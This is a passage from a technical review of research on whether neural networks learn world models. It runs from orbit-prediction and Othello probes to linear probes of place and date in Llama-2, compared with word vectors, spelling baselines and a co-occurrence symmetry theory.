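The network also can't infer the mass of a planet much lighter than its star from the trajectory, because such a planet follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass. The force, however, is proportional to the planet's mass. The researchers tried to compensate by including the true force at two points of each test system in the training data. The network would still have to learn the effect of each planet's mass from those two points, while the oracle receives the mass directly.

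But two other results suggest that this isn't the main reason for the failure. In the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces separately for each planet, which removes the effect of its mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose motion should reveal both masses. Symbolic regression then gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is simpler but still wrong.

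A small test of general-purpose language models used OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Each model received a planet's trajectory with ten force values, without being told that they were forces, and had to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor, but five solar systems per model are too few to conclude much from, and newer models might do better.

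### Othello boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues applied the same probe to networks trained on Othello, giving each board a random label. They compared each trained network with a copy that started from random weights and learned only the new tasks. The last two columns below split the trained networks' D-IB by whether two different boards have the same legal moves.

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
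|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Training on Othello did not improve either of the transformer's scores. The other four networks, all recurrent, became more consistent about identical boards but worse at telling different boards apart.

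Every network was more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks generalise partly from the set of legal moves rather than from the full position. They also fine-tuned networks to write out the whole board. Even when the resulting board was wrong, it often had exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

The grouping is only partial. A network that relied entirely on legal moves would have a D-IB of 0 for boards with the same legal moves, while the transformer's is 0.46. Boards with the same legal moves may also tend to have more discs in common. Comparing pairs of boards that differ on the same number of squares would show whether legal moves matter beyond this similarity.

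Similarity between boards is a problem for D-IB more generally. All the boards come from 210 ten-move openings that use the same moves in different orders, so many differ by only a few discs. With only 100 examples, a network that represented every square perfectly might well predict similar labels for similar boards. That would be sensible for most real questions about Othello, but D-IB counts it as an error because the labels are random.

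The networks did much better on questions with a regular answer. The researchers fine-tuned them on three such questions. Earlier training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% on which colour has more discs, from 86% to 97% on whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and from 97% to 99.6% on which colour has more discs on the edges. So what the network learned from predicting moves helps it answer new questions about the board.

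The paper also claims that networks with a better inductive bias transfer better to these questions, but the correlations it reports don't support this. It combines the two scores as R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and reports correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without their signs. The published scores of all ten networks give correlations of the same sizes, but negative, so networks with better combined scores were less accurate. Much of the negative correlation comes from the untrained RNN, whose nearly random guesses give it a D-IB of 0.99 and by far the best combined score.

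These results are consistent with the probes that read almost every square correctly from Othello-GPT. Those probes are trained on thousands of labelled positions to locate each square's contents in the activations. The inductive bias probe fine-tunes the network on 100 labelled examples and tests which features it relies on first. A network trained to predict moves has to represent the legal moves prominently near its output, so during fine-tuning it may learn to use these before the contents of individual squares. With 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.62 to 0.85, although its R-IB fell from 0.70 to 0.58.

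### Whether fine-tuning uses what the network represents

The inductive bias probe measures a network and the fine-tuning procedure together. A network that represents the state accurately will still fail the probe if fine-tuning solves a new task without using that representation.

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or the angle formed by three. The questions identified the cities only by arbitrary ID numbers, but a network trained on all seven types of question formed an internal map that linear probes could decode.

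Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned this network on questions about them. Fine-tuning on angles let the network use the new cities in other types of question too, but fine-tuning on distances taught it to answer only distance questions about them. When he fine-tuned on pairs of question types, a probe trained on the old cities made errors nearly ten times as large in locating the new ones when the pair included distance as when it did not. If the new cities were in the training data from the start, the network placed them on the map as accurately as the others. So fine-tuning can fail to add new places to a network's map even when the map is good. The orbit experiment was different, though, because it asked new questions about familiar kinds of orbit.

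*Language models also have trouble using some representations even when no fine-tuning is involved.* *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that open-weight models can learn the layout of a new set of states from their prompt and still fail at tasks that depend on it.

Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning usually does build on what a model has already learned. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuned models mostly reuse the original model's computations. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), fine-tuning improved a vision-language model's answers to questions about diagrams, but linear probes could read about as much from its activations as before. Fine-tuning may therefore have made existing information usable, although the paper notes that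 the probes could have missed some changes.

The Othello transformer's gains on questions about discs support the same conclusion. The orbit network may represent forces that fine-tuning misses, but nobody has shown that it does. Even if it does, information that fine-tuning can't reach is of little use to someone who wants to adapt a network to new scientific problems.

### Retraining with other design choices

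*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original design made Newton's law hard to learn. That design divided coordinates into bins and gave each bin its own token, represented at first by a random vector. Before training, nothing in these vectors showed that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001.

They examined the token vectors of the original orbit network and found that the best linear readout of position had an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as a blurry set of four clusters. They call this a "deal breaker", because calculating a force requires an accurate distance. That seems too strong, because they looked only at the vectors that enter the network, and later layers could combine them into a better map. The network must distinguish nearby positions somehow, or it couldn't predict orbits so accurately.

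To see what a good map requires, they trained small transformers on points moving back and forth along a line. With V bins and D training tokens, the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

When the number of bins doubles, keeping the map equally good therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data. The formula is based on results with at most 1,024 bins, and with 7,000 bins the gains from more data slowed.

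The researchers then gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so the networks didn't need to learn a map. Small errors built up as the networks predicted from their own predictions, and planets flew off or fell into the sun. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this. With the best settings for each method, the networks that used numbers predicted orbits more accurately than those that used bins.

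They still did not represent forces precisely, until Liu and colleagues changed how many past positions the network could see. In Newton's mechanics, two recent positions are enough to predict the next one. If xₜ is the position at time t, aₜ the acceleration and Δt a short time step, then

xₜ₊₁ ≈ 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + Δt² aₜ.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. The table shows how well linear probes could read the force and the ellipse's dimensions and orientation from the networks' activations.

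| Positions visible | Force, R² | Ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given only two positions seems to compute something like Newton's forces, while the one given a hundred seems to fit a Kepler ellipse and continue along it. The second network also predicts positions far into the future more accurately, probably because fitting many points averages out errors.

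These results are good evidence that design choices affect what a network represents, but weaker evidence that the network uses Newton's law. Rearranging the equation gives aₜ as a weighted sum of three positions, so a linear probe could roughly recover the direction and size of the pull along each axis from the input and a correct prediction. The overall strength of the force isn't a weighted sum of positions, so this doesn't explain why the probe also reads it so well. But a probe only shows that the force can be read from the network, and researchers would need interventions to show that the network uses it.

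A baseline from untrained networks would also help. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026), even a readout from untrained networks closely tracked a pendulum's energy. A trained network represented an energy-like quantity, but the quantity drifted when the network predicted many steps by itself. Correcting the drift improved the predictions, which is stronger evidence that the network uses a physical rule than a high R² would be.

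The retrained networks also had an easier problem. Each system contained one planet, the sun always had the same mass, and the time step was fixed, so the force depended only on the planet's position. The study does not report whether the two-position network would pass the inductive bias probe. The study also did not include a search for ellipses inside the original orbit network, so we don't know whether that network had learned Kepler's laws.

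A model that had learned to fit ellipses would have learned something compact, because a few numbers describe an ellipse, and ellipses could predict everything in the training data. In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu points out that people can predict the path of a ball without knowing Newton's equations. Failing to find Newton's law in a network therefore doesn't show that the network has only a collection of local rules. Newton's law is more useful than an ellipse when the situation changes, for example when a second star pulls the planet off its ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would cope better with such unfamiliar cases.

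## Place and date in language models, compared with word vectors

The networks in the earlier sections mostly learned from sequences about a single small world, such as a board game, a street map or a set of orbits. Language models learn from text about almost everything, and only a little of that text gives coordinates. A model can still learn that Lyon is in France and that Dante lived in the Middle Ages. It might store such facts as separate associations, or place towns on something like a map and people on something like a timeline.

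A map would be far more compact than a list of the distances between all pairs of places. Two numbers per place are enough to work out the distance and direction between any two. For 40,000 places, the map would need 80,000 numbers, while the list would need about 800 million.

### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of place and date in Llama-2, a family of open-weight models from Meta. They collected six sets of names and headlines, with entries such as "Caspian Sea", "Fenway Park", "Cleopatra" and "Stephen King's It". One set contained the 350 most famous people who died in each decade between 1000 BC and AD 2000, and another contained headlines from the *New York Times*.

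They ran each name through a model, recorded the residual stream at the name's last token after every layer, and fitted a ridge regression. This is a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. If A holds the activations, with one row per name, and Y holds the true coordinates or dates, the probe's weights W minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

Without the penalty, whose size is set by λ, a probe could memorise much of its training data, because each activation vector has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. The table shows how much of the variation the probes explained (R²) for new names, 60% of the way through each model's layers.

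| Names | Number | Probe predicts | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| US places | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
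| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Scores rose steadily over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, and Llama-2 did much better than Pythia, an older family trained on 300 billion tokens instead of 2 trillion. Nonlinear probes scored about the same as linear ones.

Putting a prompt that asks for the fact, such as "What is the latitude and longitude of", before the name made little or no difference to the probe's scores. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat. For headlines, the probe scored higher on a full stop added after the headline than on the headline's last word, perhaps because the model summarizes the sentence at the full stop.

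Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn linear representations of space and time and "possess basic ingredients of a world model". They wrote that these representations are not themselves a dynamic causal world model, and they conjectured, but did not show, that a fuller model is built on them.

### Coordinates or country labels

A linear probe can produce a good map from a model that doesn't contain one. Suppose a model has one direction for "in France", another for "in Japan", and so on for every country. The probe could multiply each direction by that country's latitude and add up the results, then do the same for longitude. It would place every French town at the centre of France. The geography would come from the labels used to train the probe, since the model would represent only which country each town is in.

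Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection themselves and tested it by leaving out one block of names at a time, such as a whole country or century. They scored the probe by its proximity error, which for a given place is the share of all predictions that land closer to the true location than the prediction for that place. Random guessing scores 0.5.

For the 70B model, leaving a country out of the probe's training data raised the average error for its places from 0.07 to 0.16. Leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to guessing. Leaving out a century barely changed the error for historical figures (0.115 to 0.119). The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for real coordinates, because broader labels could have the same effect. For example,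 if the model had a direction for "Nordic", a probe trained without any Norwegian towns would still put Norway near Sweden.

They also left out whole types of name, such as natural landmarks, to check whether cities and lakes share the same directions. The 70B model's error on world places rose only from 0.11 to 0.15. This supports a shared scheme for different kinds of place, but it doesn't show whether the model encodes coordinates or country labels, since lakes can be grouped by country just as cities can.

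### Neurons for regions and eras

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model uses the information that the probes extract by searching for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. Several of these neurons track location or date by themselves. One in the 7B model has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The researchers set this neuron to a range of fixed values while the model completed a sentence about when a famous work appeared, with the first two digits of the year given as "19". This could change the predicted decade for each of the three works they tried.

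They then switched off four neurons, one at a time, and listed the ten Wikipedia passages where this most worsened the model's next-token prediction. Without one of the space neurons, the probability of "Europe" as the next word in a sentence about Mount Etna fell by a factor of about seven (assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual). In seven of that neuron's ten passages, the next word was "Europe", "Western" or "Southern". The other space neuron's passages were all about climate, and in seven of them the model had to predict a code from the Köppen climate classification. For the two time neurons, most of the affected words were parts of titles, and only two of the 20 completed a year.

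So single neurons affect predictions about regions, climates and eras. It is less clear whether the model uses coordinates, because a neuron for "in Europe" or "tropical" would correlate with longitude or latitude and produce much the same lists. The lists also contain only the worst cases, so they don't show how much each neuron matters on average.

### Moving Tokyo to Buenos Aires

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the coordinates directly in two smaller models, GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion). They trained one probe to read a city's latitude and longitude from an intermediate layer and a separate classifier to name its country from the last layer. They then changed the intermediate activations by gradient descent, much as in the first Othello edits, and ran the remaining layers.

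In GPT-Neo, edits towards a city's true location raised the classifier's accuracy, edits away from it lowered the accuracy, and random noise made no difference. When the researchers gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change its answer. Edits to Othello-GPT's board, by contrast, replaced the old set of legal moves with the new one almost without error.

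The classifier isn't part of the language model, so Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-Neo's own next-word predictions for sentences that name a city and end with "is located in the country of". Edits towards the true location raised its accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while edits away from it cut accuracy to nearly zero. The researchers think the gain was small because the model was already close to the best it could do.

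Chen and colleagues may be right, but the collapse is weak evidence that the model uses coordinates. Edits away from the true location, unlike edits towards it, have no natural stopping point. They can continue for all 80 steps and may push the activations far outside their normal range, which could damage any prediction. Random edits of the same size would have tested this, but Chen and colleagues reported a random control only for the classifier.

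The philosophical paper *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that these edits should be judged by how probable an answer is rather than whether it is true, because a language model's task is to predict likely text. The researchers who made the edits did measure the score for the correct country as well as accuracy, and it showed the same imbalance, with an average rise of 0.01 and an average fall of 9.25.

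### Distance, direction and order

Asking which country a city is in is also a poor way to test whether a model has an internal map, because the two names often occur together in text. Questions about distance, direction or order are better, because the answers can be worked out from a map even for pairs that no text compares.

Two papers from 2024 come close to this test. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* looked for directions in Llama-2-13B that predict the number the model gives when asked, for example, when Karl Popper was born. A few directions were enough, and the same method found nothing useful when the researchers shuffled the labels. The directions predict the model's own answer rather than the true one, which ties them more closely to what the model says. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* used yes-or-no comparisons, such as whether one person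 died before another or one place is further north than another. It argues that models compare such properties within a small linear subspace, and it includes interventions for births, deaths and latitudes, although comparing two latitudes requires only one dimension of a map.

Behavioural tests suggest that a model can date two events correctly without being able to put them in order. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models could tell if one major event happened before another. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 performed at about chance. Other models improved as the events moved further apart, but even for gaps of 30 or 100 years the largest improvement was 26%, for GPT-4. The models were, however, fairly good at giving the year of an event. They all date from 2024 or earlier, and a newer model that reasons in writing could state both years and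 compare them, so the result is weak evidence about what current systems can do.

Most of the newer intervention studies concern places described in the prompt, not places the model learned about in training. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) shifted a model's activations along a direction such as "right", and the model's answer about where an object lay tended to change to match, though "in front of" was harder to steer. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also changed models' spatial answers, by patching activations from one run into another. But the features it found were largely specific to one kind of task, whereas a map should be usable for many. Its probes reached an R² of at most 0.40.

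Other work studies real geography without testing the decoded coordinates:

- *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trained a model on the relative positions of nearby places. The model could then relate pairs it had not seen together, and its activations lined up with the real layout. The paper did not analyse how the model used that layout.
- *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) patches activations between sentences that put a British place "near" a city and sentences that put it, say, five miles away. This targets the wording of a distance more than the location of the place.
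- *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether models learn a coherent map or associations between text and location. It adds location encodings to a model to encourage a map to form.

For dates, *Time Travel Engine* (2026) steered models along a direction for time, which shifted the style and ideas of their writing towards another era. This shows that the direction affects what the models write, but a model could write in the style of 1900 without knowing which of two events came first.

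A more decisive experiment would change a recent model's internal location for one real city, then ask the model for that city's distance and direction from many others. If the model uses a map, all the answers should change to fit the same new location.

### The same probes on word vectors

Another way to test the claim about maps is to see how well the probes work on something that plainly has no map, such as static word vectors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) probed three early language models for city locations and, according to Barenholtz, found that they did no better than word vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark considered that study too limited because its models were so small, but they did not test word vectors on their own data. Barenholtz did so in 2026.

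He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so "Carl Sagan" became the midpoint between the vectors for "Carl" and "Sagan". With the original training and test split and the same kind of probe, three standard sets of word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on the coordinates of world places and 0.42 to 0.57 on years of death.

Averaging handles names badly because it can't distinguish two towns called London or recognise a person whose name is a pair of common words. Barenholtz therefore added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which has one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. It learns each vector from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. These entity vectors existed for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures, and the table compares all the representations on only the names that had them.

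| Representation | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Places, median error | Figures, R² | Figures, median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, words averaged | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
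| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors match Pythia's R² for places, and their R² for years of death is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. These vectors are looked up in a fixed table, with no network to process the name or reason about geography, so an R² of 0.8 is not enough to show that a language model has gone beyond associations between words. Similarly, *The Other Mind* (2025) found that the way language models arrange years internally has a counterpart in separate embedding models, which suggests that some of the structure comes from the training text.

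### How a high R² can come from sorting by country

Barenholtz also tried a predictor that is given only each place's country and always answers with that country's average coordinates. It reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2's scores.

Suppose three countries each have three towns. Probe A puts every town at the centre of its country. Probe B also places the countries correctly but reverses the order of the towns within each. Probe C orders the towns within each country correctly but puts the southern country 10° too far north and the northern one 10° too far south.

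| Town | True latitude | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South 1 | 8° | 10° | 12° | 18° |
| South 2 | 10° | 10° | 10° | 20° |
| South 3 | 12° | 10° | 8° | 22° |
| Middle 1 | 28° | 30° | 32° | 28° |
| Middle 2 | 30° | 30° | 30° | 30° |
| Middle 3 | 32° | 30° | 28° | 32° |
| North 1 | 48° | 50° | 52° | 38° |
| North 2 | 50° | 50° | 50° | 40° |
| North 3 | 52° | 50° | 48° | 42° |

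R² compares a probe's squared errors with the squared distances of the true values from their overall average. The average latitude here is 30°, and those squared distances add up to 2,424. The squared errors add up to 24 for probe A, 96 for probe B and 600 for probe C, so

R² for A = 1 − 24/2,424 ≈ 0.99

R² for B = 1 − 96/2,424 ≈ 0.96

R² for C = 1 − 600/2,424 ≈ 0.75.

Probe B gets a far higher R² than probe C even though it orders the places within every country backwards. Nearly all the variation in latitude is between countries, so R² almost entirely measures how well a probe separates the countries.

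### Order within a country

To measure order separately, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the true coordinates and the predictions, then calculated the correlation, r, between the remainders. In the example, r is −1 for probe B and 1 for probe C. Probe A's predictions don't vary within a country, so its r is counted as 0.

On the full set of names that GloVe covers, Llama-2's predictions had within-country correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.20 and 0.12 for Pythia and 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Even Llama-2's correlation for latitude accounts for only about 12% of the variation within countries. The detail that its probe adds within countries is mostly error, because R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93 when Barenholtz replaced each prediction with Llama-2's average prediction for the true country.

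Llama-2 orders places within continents much better than GloVe, with an r of 0.80 for latitude against 0.33. But the predictor that uses only the country scores 0.92 on this measure, so most of Llama-2's advantage could come from recognising countries.

Barenholtz then removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country. R² fell to 0.01 or less, which fits the country-label account. However, a new probe trained on the remaining activations ordered places within countries better than the original probe, with an r of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe probably made little use of this information because separating countries reduced its squared error much more. When Barenholtz also removed the part predictable from static word vectors, r was still 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore holds a fair amount of information about location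 within countries that cannot be linearly predicted from country labels or word vectors. Barenholtz's summary that every representation orders places poorly within countries is true of the standard probe but understates what the activations contain.

For historical figures, the groups were centuries. No probe ordered people well within a century (r was at most 0.12), and a predictor that knew only the century scored an R² of 1.00. This comparison is less damaging to the idea of a timeline, because a century is a date to the nearest hundred years, whereas a model could learn countries as categories without any notion of latitude. A model that sorted everyone into the right century would therefore have a coarse timeline. With a median error of 84 years, Llama-2 is not reliably even that accurate.

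### Leaving out whole continents and periods

If the activations contained latitude and longitude along fixed directions, a probe trained on four continents should also work on the fifth. Barenholtz left out each of five continents in turn, and for every representation the probes did worse than always guessing the average location of the held-out places. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both when places were split at random between training and testing. With the Americas left out, the Llama-2 probe's median error for places there was 27° of latitude and 153° of longitude.

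Leaving out a continent is a harder test than leaving out one country, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, because a missing country still has neighbours in the training data. The failure counts against a simple linear map of latitude and longitude, but a map of positions on a globe could fail too, because longitude jumps from 180° to −180° in the Pacific and no weighted sum of those positions could recover it everywhere. Chen and colleagues had noticed this problem and trained some of their probes to minimise distance over the Earth's surface instead. Testing such probes on missing continents would be fairer.

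Language models did slightly better than static word vectors when a period was missing from the probe's training data. When Barenholtz left out each of five blocks of years in turn, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2, 0.11 for Pythia, and negative for the static vectors. But for the three middle blocks, which have training data on both sides, Llama-2's median errors were between 97 and 133 years. Each block covers a little over two centuries, so always guessing its middle year would have given a median error of about 55 years. The probe evidently can't estimate dates precisely within a period it wasn't trained on.

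### The language model's advantage

Llama-2 has a modestly higher R² than the entity vectors but a much smaller median error, 758 km compared with 2,448 km. Pythia has about the same R² as the entity vectors but half their median error. R² can hide this difference because it depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent can cancel out many good predictions.

The entity vectors also have an advantage over the language models because each name is already matched to the right Wikipedia article, whereas a language model has to work out which person or place a name refers to. The vectors come from Wikipedia, the source of most of the place names. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that place and date can be read out this well from fixed associations, rather than as a fair comparison with the language models.

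The models' advantage also doesn't come merely from combining the tokens of a name. Averaging Llama-2's own input vectors over each name gave an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about as good as ordinary word vectors. The rest of the improvement must come from the model's layers. The layers could be adding a richer version of the same associations or something more like a map, and Barenholtz says his comparison can't fully separate the two. He says he is not claiming that language models lack world models. He tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, and his method can't address interventions or behaviour.

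### What spelling alone gives away

The names contain clues to location. About a quarter of the place names in the world dataset originally included a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The state's name was then no longer the last token, but it was still in the model's input.

Garg measured how informative such clues are. His baseline uses counts of every sequence of two to four characters in a name, without a language model. He set the maximum score to 1 and calculated how much of the gap between the baseline and 1 the published probes close.

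| Names | Spelling floor, R² | Headroom recovered, 7B | Headroom recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

For places around the world, the spelling of a name predicts location slightly better than Barenholtz's averaged word vectors do, but Llama-2 predicts it much better than either. The model must be adding information that the spelling doesn't contain, such as facts about the places learned in training.

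The size of this advantage depends a good deal on the choice of floor. With entity vectors as the floor and the same ceiling, Barenholtz's scores imply that Llama-2-7B closes about half the gap between floor and ceiling for places and a tenth for years of death. These figures are rough, and they penalize the language model for having to identify each name. But they show that most of its apparent knowledge of dates, in particular, is also available from fixed associations.

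For New York City, by contrast, the 7B model's score of 0.22 is below the spelling floor, and the 70B model's 0.36 is within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). Gurnee and Tegmark had interpreted the larger model's better score as a sign that big enough models could form detailed maps of single cities. Garg points out that a larger model might simply make better use of borough names and street numbers, which would also explain why the probes did little better than chance on a borough left out of their training data.

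## How word statistics produce maps and timelines

Static word vectors contain much of the information about places and dates that probes find in language models. These vectors are derived from counts of which words appear near each other, so the counts must contain something like a map and a timeline.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain how word statistics produce maps and timelines. They assume that how often two time or place words occur together, relative to how common each word is, depends only on the distance between the times or places named. For example, April and June would have the same relative co-occurrence as September and November, because both pairs are two months apart. They call this translation symmetry, because shifting both words by the same amount leaves their relative co-occurrence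 unchanged. From this assumption they derive the shape the word vectors must take.

### Twelve months on a circle

Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ how common each word is. The score for a pair is approximately

log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ),

which is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts and positive if they do so more often. Here are some invented scores, C(d), for two months that are d months apart around the year:

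| Months apart, d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, C(d) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A score of 0.6 means neighbouring months occur together about 1.8 times as often as they would by chance. The scores form a 12 × 12 matrix M, with the months numbered from 0 for January to 11 for December. Each row is a copy of the row above, shifted by one place.

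An eigenvector of M is a list of twelve numbers that, when multiplied by M, gives the same list times a constant, called the eigenvalue. One wave that completes a cycle each year has the value cos(30° × j) for month j. It is 1 in January, 0 in April and −1 in July.

To multiply M by this wave, take a month i and add up the wave's values in all twelve months, each weighted by that month's score with i. The month d places later and the month d places earlier have the same score, and their wave values add up to

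cos(30°(i + d)) + cos(30°(i − d)) = 2 cos(30°d) × cos(30°i).

So each pair contributes a multiple of cos(30°i), which is the wave's own value in month i. The month itself and the month opposite it have no partner, but they also contribute multiples of cos(30°i). The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is

C(0) + 2C(1)cos 30° + 2C(2)cos 60° + 2C(3)cos 90° + 2C(4)cos 120° + 2C(5)cos 150° + C(6)cos 180°

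= 1 + 1.04 + 0.30 + 0 + 0 + 0.17 + 0.10 = 2.61.

The same steps work for the sine wave, which has the same eigenvalue, and for faster waves, with 30° replaced by 60°, 90° and so on.

| Cycles per year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 2.70 | 2.61 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The wave with no cycles has the same value in every month, so it doesn't distinguish one month from another, and subtracting the average month vector removes it.

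Methods such as word2vec adjust the word vectors until the dot product of any two is close to the pair's score. Short vectors can't match every score, and the best they can do is keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. The two strongest waves therefore give month j the coordinates

√(2.61 / 6) × (cos(30°j), sin(30°j)) = 0.66 × (cos(30°j), sin(30°j)),

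where the 6 is the sum of the squares of the wave's twelve values. January is at (0.66, 0), February at (0.57, 0.33), April at (0, 0.66) and July at (−0.66, 0). The months lie on a circle in calendar order, although the method never sees a calendar.

These two waves account for 56% of the variation among the month vectors. The next two go around a smaller circle twice a year, which bends the first circle into a saddle shape.

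### Years and places

Years don't wrap around. For these, Karkada and colleagues assume that the score falls off exponentially with the gap between two years, as e^(−gap/σ), where σ sets how quickly. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they need not complete whole cycles. The first rises over most of the period, the second peaks in the middle, and later ones oscillate faster. A wave with frequency k has the strength

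√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)),

so slow waves are stronger than fast ones. Plotting the two strongest against each other gives an open, bent curve, and the rest add ripples to it. For places, the waves run across a map in two dimensions.

A linear probe can recover dates from this curve because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. If x is a position between −1 and 1, then

x = (2/π) × (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

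The first wave accounts for 61% of the variation in x, the first three for 83% and the first ten for 94%. Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this result for evenly spaced points that wrap around. Their formula implies that halving the squared error takes about twice as many components on a timeline and four times as many on a map.

A few slow waves are therefore enough for a reasonably good R², but the finer detail depends on faster, weaker waves. This fits Barenholtz's finding that word vectors separate countries much better than they order the places within them.

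### Tests on Wikipedia and language models

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most common words and a window of 16 words on either side. The scores for pairs of months depended almost entirely on how far apart the months were, and followed the exponential rule closely except for a month paired with itself. The rule also fitted years, with some distortion around the two world wars, which many articles discuss.

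They estimated σ from these counts and used it to predict the shape of the vectors. Word vectors trained on the same text formed the predicted circle for months and the predicted open curve for the years 1700 to 2020. The predicted relative strengths of the waves were about right, but the predicted overall scale was usually off, probably because real scores break one of the theory's simplifying assumptions, that no eigenvalue is negative.

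The same shapes appeared in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. For the 48 contiguous US states, the main patterns in its activations varied slowly across the map, much as in a model where the scores depend only on distance. The evidence for states is weaker, because the researchers chose the distance model's parameters and judged the match by eye. They also left out Gemma's strongest pattern, which reflected whether a state's name had one token or two.

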